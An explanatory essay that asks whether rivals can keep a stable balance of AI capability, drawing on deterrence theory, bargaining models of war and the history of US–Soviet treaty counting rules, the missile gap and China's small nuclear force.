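# Whether rivals can hold a stable balance of AI capability

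## What parity, balance and deterrence mean

Strategic parity is rough equality between rival states on some stated measure of capability. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union measured it mainly by counting missiles, bombers and nuclear warheads, and from the 1970s they signed treaties that capped the counts. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on what nuclear history can teach about new technologies, names America and China as today's technological superpowers. The two compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but they have no agreed unit for comparing them. Most of the concepts for thinking about AI rivalry come from nuclear strategists, who spent decades working out how a balance of forces affects the chance of war.

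A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, while an algorithm alters the numbers to improve the outputs. Compute is the processing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, estimate that the largest current models were built with more than ten billion times the compute of the largest in 2010. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Since late 2024, models have been able to use extra compute to reason before they answer, which makes them harder to measure. Pruet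 and colleagues point out that a model can fail a task when it reasons briefly and pass when it reasons for longer, so its score depends partly on how much compute the tester allows.

### Equal forces and stable forces

The balance between two rivals is their relative strength, equal or not, and parity means they are about equal. Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an action by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by making the action likely to fail, which strategists call denial. *Understanding Deterrence*, a survey chapter on the theory, warns against judging the strength of deterrence from the balance of forces alone, because the attacker's motivation also matters, as does clarity about what the defender means to protect.

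*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) gave the nuclear version of this warning. Deterrence requires a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. Many Americans thought instead that their country had to match Soviet weapons, while others thought matching was pointless because a handful of bombs would deter anyone. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would hold off a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber facing such an attack would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the ten stood far apart in strong shelters. Any survivor would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel, a way past the air defences and a target that civil defence had not emptied.

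Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, compared a nuclear standoff to a gunfight in the Old West. The revolver made two men equal because either could kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling concluded that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

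Schelling also gave a numerical example. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. If two states have 150 missiles each, whichever fires everything first leaves the other with about 75, which is too few, so the balance is unstable despite exact parity. If one state has 400 missiles and the other 700, about 125 of the smaller state's missiles survive a full attack by the larger, and about 500 of the larger state's survive a full attack by the smaller. Either state could still retaliate, so this balance is stable even though the forces are unequal. The example assumes that the attacker fires in one salvo and cannot see which shots missed, and Schelling thought it far too simplified to be much of an argument for arms races, but it does show that the ratio between two forces is,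 on its own, a poor guide to stability.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a short formal treatment, turns the same idea into a number. For each side, take the damage it could inflict by striking first and subtract the damage it could inflict after being struck. The difference is that side's penalty for waiting, and the two penalties multiplied together measure instability. On this measure the early American monopoly counts as stable, because the Soviet Union had nothing to lose by waiting, while the later period in which both sides had large but vulnerable forces counts as unstable. (Stable is plainly not the same as fair, or as comfortable for the weaker side.)

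American officials of the time had similar worries, despite a large lead in atomic weapons. According to Gerson's history in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 against 25 Soviet ones, and 1,169 against 120 two years later. NSC-68, the policy paper that shaped early American Cold War strategy, had already warned in 1950 that two large atomic arsenals might incite war if a surprise attack could cancel the American advantage.

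These dangers are covered by two terms, crisis stability and arms-race stability, which together make up strategic stability. By the definition Acton (2013) prefers in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, a crisis is stable if neither side has or perceives a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its force out of fear that the other would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a later crisis. Acton treats the two as the same phenomenon at different speeds, and his cases fit this well. In October 1969 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack and put China's nuclear forces on alert. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had studied a first strike the previous summer, which was part of why he sent missiles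 to Cuba.

Not all governments define stability this way. According to Arbatov (2022), American and Soviet negotiators adopted the idea in the late 1980s to replace "equality and equal security", a phrase too vague to negotiate with, and in June 1990 they jointly defined stability as the removal of incentives for a nuclear first strike. According to Acton, Chinese writers often treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and infer that the classic theory cannot apply directly to China's relationship with the United States because it is so unequal. If that view persists, Washington and Beijing could discuss stability in AI while seeking different things.

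A more basic objection is that the theory exaggerates the role of weapons, because wars have political causes. Acton agrees that the causes are political. He claims only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, nobody should feel pressure to attack first.

### Two routes from relative strength to war

Strategists of Schelling's generation mostly asked when a state would fear waiting, whereas the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could bargain. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that, because war destroys things both sides value, some peaceful division should always be better for both. Suppose two states dispute $100. War would cost each $20, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general,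 if state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Inequality shifts this range in the stronger side's favour but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, A will hold out for $70. B would now expect a net loss from war, so it should accept what is left.

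A deal that both sides prefer to war can vanish if they disagree about who is stronger. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. With these costs, the deal disappears once each side puts its own chances above 70 per cent. Rational leaders should notice that they cannot both be right and share what they know. Fearon's explanation of why they don't is the most useful part of the argument for any rivalry in a hidden capability. A state has private information about its own forces and reasons to misrepresent them. It may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or conceal it because disclosure would help the enemy prepare.

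Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country's chances were about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of its own reformed army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Announcing its strength would have achieved nothing, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

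Rivals can agree about their relative strength and still go to war. A state may judge its rival's forces correctly but misjudge how much the rival is willing to suffer. War can also start without any misjudgement, through what Fearon calls the commitment problem.

In a two-year version of the example, the states have $100 to divide each year. A war in the first year still costs each side $20, and the winner takes both years' money. State B has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 to B and $20 to A, so both would do better with a split of $150 for B and $50 for A. Even if B took the whole $100 this year, A would have to give it another $50 next year to reach that split. But A could then expect $70 from fighting, so it would give B no more than $30. B knows this, and attacks because the most it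 can get from peace is $130. War happens even though neither side has lied and both agree on the balance in each year. If B's chance had fallen only to 70 per cent, its threat to fight in the second year would still have been worth $50, and it would have preferred $150 from peace to $140 from war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) states that, in general, attack becomes rational when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure for itself by fighting, which is the amount that peace saves. In the example, the amount that A can secure by force jumps from $20 to $70, a shift of $50, while peace saves only $40. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a shift spread over many periods gives the rising state time to buy off its rival.

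First-strike advantages cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of two equal states dividing a single $100, if whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time, each state needs $55 to refrain from attacking. Together they need $110, which is more than there is to share. This is a bargaining version of Schelling's gunfight, and it arises even though the two states are at parity. Fearon doubts that any real war began for this reason alone. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats settled. He thinks that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes it easier for other problems to cause war.

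Better information about relative strength helps with the first route but not the second. It can even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. This analysis treats each state as a single, rational actor. Fearon adopts that simplification openly, setting aside leaders who misjudge the harm war would do or leave others to suffer it.

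### Five tests of a measure

A measure of capability can bring rivals' estimates of each other closer together, and it can give them something to limit by agreement, so that power shifts more slowly. Whether a measure can do either depends on five things, and warheads, with the missiles and bombers that carry them, do well on several.

1. Outsiders can count it. Missile silos and bombers are large and hard to hide, and a satellite can photograph them.
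2. The count stays valid. A missile takes years to build and then stays in service for decades, so last year's figure is still roughly right.
3. One unit fits both sides. American and Soviet warheads differed in power and accuracy but did the same job, and negotiators covered the differences with counting rules, which are agreed conventions that assign a number to a weapon whatever it really carries.
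4. It predicts the outcome of a conflict. Warheads do less well here. The number likely to survive an attack says a good deal about the damage a state could do in return, and the total says much less. Scholars still dispute whether having more of them wins crises.
5. Showing it leaves the capability intact. A state can parade a missile, or let an inspector look at it, and the missile works as before. Japan's war plan of 1904 fails this test completely.

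Even good measures of military strength, such as counts of bombers and missiles, have limits. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military analysis, judged it fairly safe to ignore the possibility that some secret device had transformed the military situation. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later, Wohlstetter noted, it was common knowledge that those missiles would carry hydrogen warheads. A correct count of bombers and missiles would not have fixed Blackett's calculations, because what had changed was the kind of warhead the missiles could carry.

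Schelling had a related concern about the second test. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) observed that the analysis behind any arms limit quickly goes out of date. For example, a satellite that both sides welcome this year because it gives warning may turn out next year to be excellent for finding targets, even though the number of satellites would be the same.

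## How US–Soviet treaties counted missiles and warheads

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, they had different mixes of weapons. The Americans had far more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The Soviets were building more and larger land-based missiles. To define equality between these forces, negotiators had to choose a unit, agree how much each weapon counted in it, and decide which weapons to leave out. They made these choices differently in each treaty, so parity on paper always depended partly on what they had negotiated.

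### SALT I: a freeze on launchers

SALT I, the interim agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited launchers. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires a missile, and each counted as one however many warheads its missile carried. The text (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *SALT I*) barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, but gave no figure for the silos they already had. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

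Soviet negotiators still thought these terms too generous to the Americans. In a formal statement, they counted allied submarines on the American side, which brought the Western total to up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers, and claimed the right to build more if the allies did. They also wanted to discuss closing American submarine bases abroad. The American delegation rejected the statement. Both sides repeated their positions on the day of signing, so they signed the limit without agreeing on whether allied submarines counted.

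The two sides also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", although the agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. The Americans announced that they would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets did not accept this definition.

The largest omissions were bombers and warheads. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads, each of which can strike a different target. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, traces the omission of MIRVs to the postponement of the talks from autumn 1968 to late 1969. During the delay, the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the negotiators then placed no restrictions on them. Either side could therefore replace 100 single-warhead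 missiles with 100 three-warhead missiles, increasing its warheads from 100 to 300 without changing its launcher count.

### Equal ceilings

The higher Soviet numbers alarmed Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state. American leads in bombers and MIRVs offset the Soviet numbers, but the agreement didn't count either. When Congress approved SALT I in September 1972, it adopted Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the levels allowed to the Soviet Union.

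President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side could have a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. To reach the agreement, Brezhnev stopped insisting on compensation for allied submarines and for American aircraft based within range of Soviet territory. Ford let the Soviet Union keep its very large missiles, for which the United States had no modern equivalent.

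It took almost five more years to turn these terms into SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979. The treaty text, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets nested limits. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 during 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of MIRV missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 could be launchers of MIRV missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be on land. Strategists feared land-based MIRV missiles most in a first strike, because land-based missiles were then the most accurate. Within these limits, each government could choose its own mix.

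Each side also declared what it had on the day of signing:

| Forces declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for MIRV missiles | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for MIRV missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union had 221 more launchers and bombers in total, while the United States had 294 more launchers for MIRV missiles. The American total included bombers in storage, because the treaty counted stored weapons until their owner dismantled them. To get down to 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33.

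Neither country ratified the treaty, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both honoured its terms until 1986.

The count left out one growing fleet of Soviet bombers on the strength of diplomatic assurances. The Americans called the bomber the Backfire and suspected that it could reach the United States. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that it was a medium-range aircraft, that the Soviet Union would not extend its range, even by refuelling it in flight, and that production would not speed up. He then confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter's government replied that it was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments.

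### Counting what a satellite can see

Launchers were a convenient unit for both governments because each could count the other's without permission. Under both SALT agreements, each side checked the other by "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to hide things deliberately. SALT II also banned covering silos with shelters that would impede the view.

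Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so negotiators relied on flight tests, which the other side could observe. They used the tests as a proxy for warheads, much as a count of chips might serve as a proxy for AI capability. Radar could track a missile's release of its warheads, and listening posts could pick up its telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if some of them carried only one warhead. Any launcher of a type built and tested for MIRV missiles also counted as a MIRV launcher.

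SALT II's counting rules deliberately overstated some forces. Near the Soviet towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, single-warhead and multiple-warhead (MIRV) missiles stood in silos that looked much alike, and the two sides agreed to count every ICBM launcher there as a MIRV launcher. The treaty also capped the warheads on each existing missile type at the highest number tested on it. The cap for the American Minuteman III was seven, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to. If a missile performed the maneuvers for releasing a warhead without releasing one, that counted as a release.

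Aircraft posed a similar problem because a tanker or patrol plane can share an airframe with a bomber. The treaty exempted such aircraft only if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same type as one of its heavy bombers and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

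### Six ways to compare two arsenals

Launchers were easy to count, but analysts used at least five other measures to judge what the forces could do. One was the number of warheads, which limits how many separate targets a force can attack. Another was megatonnage, the total explosive yield in millions of tons of TNT. A third was throw-weight, which SALT II defines as the combined weight of a missile's re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences. Throw-weight indicates potential because a missile that can lift more can later carry more or bigger warheads.

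Total megatonnage exaggerates the value of large bombs, since much of a large explosion's energy goes into destroying the same place more thoroughly. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area inside that distance grows with the yield to the power two-thirds. This gives a fourth measure, equivalent megatonnage. For *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each:

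equivalent megatonnage = *N* × *Y*^(2/3)

Suppose one missile carries a single 9-megaton warhead and another carries ten warheads of 0.5 megatons. On total yield the single warhead wins, by 9 megatons to 5. On equivalent megatonnage it loses, by about 4.3 to 6.3. (Some analysts lowered the exponent to one-half for yields above a megaton, because few targets are large enough to absorb so much blast. That would cut the big warhead's score to 3.)

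Neither figure says much about attacks on missile silos, which are small targets that engineers have hardened against blast. A warhead has to land close to a silo to destroy it. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads will fall. Hard-target lethality, the last of the measures, divides equivalent megatonnage by the square of the CEP:

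lethality = *N* × *Y*^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

If the ten small warheads land twice as close to their targets as the big one, their combined lethality is four times 6.3, or about 25, compared with 4.3 for the big one. Halving the CEP raises lethality as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Engineers can improve accuracy by changing the guidance system inside a missile without changing how it looks from outside, so the most informative of these measures is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

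To slow improvements in missile quality, SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, or at all in the number of stages or the type of propellant. Accuracy was not on the list, so a country could give an old missile much better guidance without creating a new type.

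In the late 1970s the Soviet Union led in launchers and throw-weight, while the United States led in bombers, total warheads and, by most estimates, accuracy. American officials called this "essential equivalence". They meant that each side's advantages offset the other's and that nobody, including allies and the Soviet leadership, should see the United States as inferior. In using the phrase, they acknowledged that there was no common unit for comparing advantages such as throw-weight and accuracy, so whether the two sides were equivalent remained a matter of judgement.

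### The window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of NSC-68 and later helped negotiate SALT, thought that the advantages did not offset each other. From the mid-1970s he argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs with only part of its own force. The SALT II figures made this plausible. Every type of Soviet ICBM with MIRVs had flown with four or more warheads, and the largest, the SS-18, had flown with ten. The 608 launchers the Soviet Union declared for these missiles could therefore deliver at least 2,432 warheads. Aiming two at each of the 1,054 American silos would take 2,108.

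Nitze worried about the choice a president would face after a Soviet first strike, not about whether the United States could retaliate. The surviving submarines carried missiles too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so the president could do little with them except attack cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in reply. The president might then think it better not to retaliate. If both governments could foresee this, Soviet leaders might push harder in a crisis without firing anything. Ronald Reagan campaigned on the problem in 1980, and politicians used the phrase "window of vulnerability" for the years before new American weapons could fix it.

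Critics accepted much of the arithmetic about silos but thought it irrelevant. In his State of the Union address in January 1979, Carter said that a single Poseidon submarine carried enough warheads to destroy every large and medium-sized city in the Soviet Union. The figures in the treaty texts make this plausible. SALT I lists 656 launchers on 41 American submarines, or 16 each, and the Poseidon missile had flown with up to fourteen warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, had asked in 1974 what anyone could do with strategic superiority at such levels, although he later disowned the remark.

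In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, added an argument about timing. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases before the crews took off. But their missiles would explode well before ICBMs from the Soviet Union reached the American silos, so the United States could launch its own missiles in between. If the Soviet Union used ICBMs against both the bases and the silos, the bombers would have time to escape. The silos therefore looked much less vulnerable as part of the whole force than they did when analysts considered them alone.

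The estimate for the silos depended heavily on the assumed accuracy of Soviet warheads. A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²), where *r* is the distance within which the explosion is fatal to the silo. Schelling's even chance is the case where *r* equals the CEP. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two were aimed at each, 4 per cent of the silos would survive, or about 42. If the true CEP were a third larger than assumed, the chance per warhead would fall to 60 per cent and about 169 silos would survive, four times as many. In the mid-1980s, American intelligence lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles.

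Nitze's critics had a much stronger case on whether the United States could still retaliate. His fear of pressure in a crisis was harder to answer because it depended on what leaders would believe about the balance. Equal limits on launchers could not settle what they would believe, and the two camps drew opposite conclusions about who was ahead from the same treaty data.

### START I: warheads by convention

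The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited warheads but did not count the actual number on each weapon. According to NTI's *START I Treaty*, each side had seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles. The treaty also limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 metric tons and allowed each side 154 heavy ICBMs with a total of 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile. These two limits mattered mostly to the Soviet Union, which had larger missiles.

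The treaty "attributed" a number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting the warheads on each one. The two governments listed a number for each existing type, and every deployed missile of that type added that number to the total. For a new type, the number was the most warheads it had carried in any test. A government could have cheated by testing a large missile with a few warheads and adding more later, so the treaty also set a minimum for new types. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest re-entry vehicle. If a new missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 150 kilograms, 40 per cent of the throw-weight would be 800 kilograms, enough for five such vehicles. The missile would then count as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner had tested it with three.

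A country could also lower the warhead count for some existing missile types by removing warheads, up to a total reduction of 1,250. If it removed more than two from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

The treaty counted far fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These rates applied to the first 150 such American bombers, which counted as 1,500 warheads but could carry 3,000, and to the first 180 Soviet ones, which counted as 1,440 but could carry 2,880. A bomber armed only with bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many it carried. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation connects the treaty's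 counting rules with the technical difficulty of verification. The low bomber counts also had a strategic reason. They encouraged both sides to rely more on bombers than on missiles, and bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back.

Satellites could not check all of this, so the treaty also required data sharing and inspections. The governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and notified each other when weapons moved or the figures changed. They also had to broadcast the telemetry from missile tests unencrypted, apart from a small annual quota of exempt tests, and hand over recordings afterwards. Inspectors could visit bases to compare the declared figures with what was there. They could examine a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed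 to it, and visit suspect sites to look for the secret assembly of mobile missiles. Mobile missiles were harder to track than missiles in silos because they could be driven away between satellite passes. Except during permitted movements, the treaty confined them to small restricted areas with at most ten launchers in each. It also required each missile to have a unique identifying mark.

### New START: a real count, with one large exception

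By 2010, when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the two governments had enough experience with inspections to count the actual warheads on missiles. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limits each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly.

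The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the inspections worked. The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The covers let a government prove how many warheads it had without revealing how they were built, which is why warheads do so well on the last of the five tests of a measure.

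Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association calls this rule arbitrary but explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would find nothing to count. Under this rule, a country with 60 bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles would be exactly at the limit of 1,550. If it filled every bomber with bombs and cruise missiles from storage, it would have between 2,450 and 2,690 warheads deployed.

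New Paradigms Forum's critical essay *The "New START" Agreement* used the bomber rule to dispute the claim that the treaty cut arsenals by a third, and doubted that it would necessarily reduce deployed warheads. The objection to the headline figure is fair. The limit of 1,550 is 74 per cent below START I's 6,000, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. An American bomber with cruise missiles could count as ten warheads under the old treaty and one under the new, so the count for a fleet of 50 such aircraft would have fallen by 450 without the removal of any weapons. The missile count, however, was the most accurate that the two countries ever agreed on, and missiles matter most for a first strike.

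Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not accept, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two sides had taken four decades to agree to count the warheads on each missile. Without inspections and declared data, neither government can now check that number, though both can still count silos and submarines by satellite.

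There is no sign yet of a replacement treaty. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants a new era of arms control that includes China, but that no negotiations have begun with either China or Russia. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

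Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three nuclear peers, the United States, Russia and China. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If each country had 1,550 warheads, any one of them would face 3,100 if the other two acted together. If the United States and Russia each insisted on matching the other two combined, both could do so only if China had no warheads.

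## Deterrence when the balance is misread or unequal

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for more than two decades before they signed their first limit on missiles. For most of that time their forces were far from equal, and between 1957 and 1961 many Americans thought the Soviet Union, which was the weaker side, was pulling ahead. China relied for decades on a much smaller force and kept its size secret. If deterrence needs parity, or agreement about who has what, it should have failed in at least one of these cases.

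### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had almost no sources inside the Soviet missile programme, so they estimated what Soviet factories could build. In December 1957 they expected up to ten prototype ICBMs to be in service by mid-1959. By August 1958, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962.

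Khrushchev encouraged the error by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, includes an internal history recording that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

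The American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list each agency's 1960 forecasts, and the table compares these with the estimates of September 1961.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
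| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest figures throughout. Bird and Bird suspect self-interest, while the Arms Control Association thinks the motives are hard to establish. Officials made a clearer mistake until January 1960 by comparing the missiles the Soviet Union could build with the missiles the United States planned to build. The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and it never had more than the United States during the supposed gap.

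Reconnaissance satellites ended the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A photograph of one empty forest still could not rule out missiles in the next. Over the following year analysts crossed suspected sites off their list, and Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

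In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational long-range missile launchers. By September they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, although they claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely deployment areas. According to the September estimate, since published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), even this small force was a grave threat to a number of American cities but only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

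Khrushchev gained little abroad from the false belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for Berlin. They refused together, and he let the deadline pass. The belief had much more effect on American spending and politics. After Sputnik, the US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet missile lead an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

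In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Khrushchev had set another deadline for Berlin that June, but he withdrew it four days before the speech, so the speech itself cannot have caused the withdrawal. Kennedy's government kept building missiles even though the gap had vanished.

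Some historians connect the correction to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. By moving some of these weapons to Cuba, Khrushchev could threaten American cities quickly and cheaply. He planned to put 40 launchers there, more than most American agencies had estimated for the entire Soviet ICBM force in September 1961. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he may have hoped for leverage over Berlin. He made the decision in the spring of 1962, about half a year after Gilpatric's speech. The link to the correction is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it because it fits all of these motives.

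If the link is real, better information did not make both sides safer. Khrushchev's bluff had given his small force some protection, because Americans who believed he had hundreds of missiles had little reason to think they could destroy them all. By late 1961 the Americans knew he had few, and satellites were locating them. The missiles sat at fixed sites with no hardening against blast. Soviet leaders now had more reason to fear a first strike than when the Americans had overestimated the Soviet missile force.

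The Soviet Union then built more missiles than the American agencies had foreseen. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* traces this second error to analysts who did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. Misreading the balance contributed a good deal to the arms race in these years, though it did not cause a nuclear war.

### China's small, secret force

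China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but in the mid-1990s it had only about 20 ICBMs that could reach the continental United States, which was then reducing towards START I's limit of 6,000 warheads. China's missiles used liquid fuel, so an enemy could destroy them while crews were fuelling them. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) uses Chinese military texts and interviews with Chinese experts to explain why China accepted this position. Its leaders saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail. They wanted the smallest force that could survive a first strike and retaliate, although they often doubted that theirs could.

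The political scientists Devin Hagerty, Avery Goldstein and Wu Riqiang explain how so weak a force could deter. Their term is "first-strike uncertainty": an attacker holds back if it cannot be sure of destroying everything. Suppose a country has *n* missiles, and an attacker has a probability *q* of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one missile survives is:

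1 − *q*^*n*

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives. This calculation leaves out the risk that the defender has hidden missiles, which would survive an attack on the ones the attacker knows about. Goldstein argued that during the Cold War the possibility of one Chinese missile getting through was enough to deter an attack.

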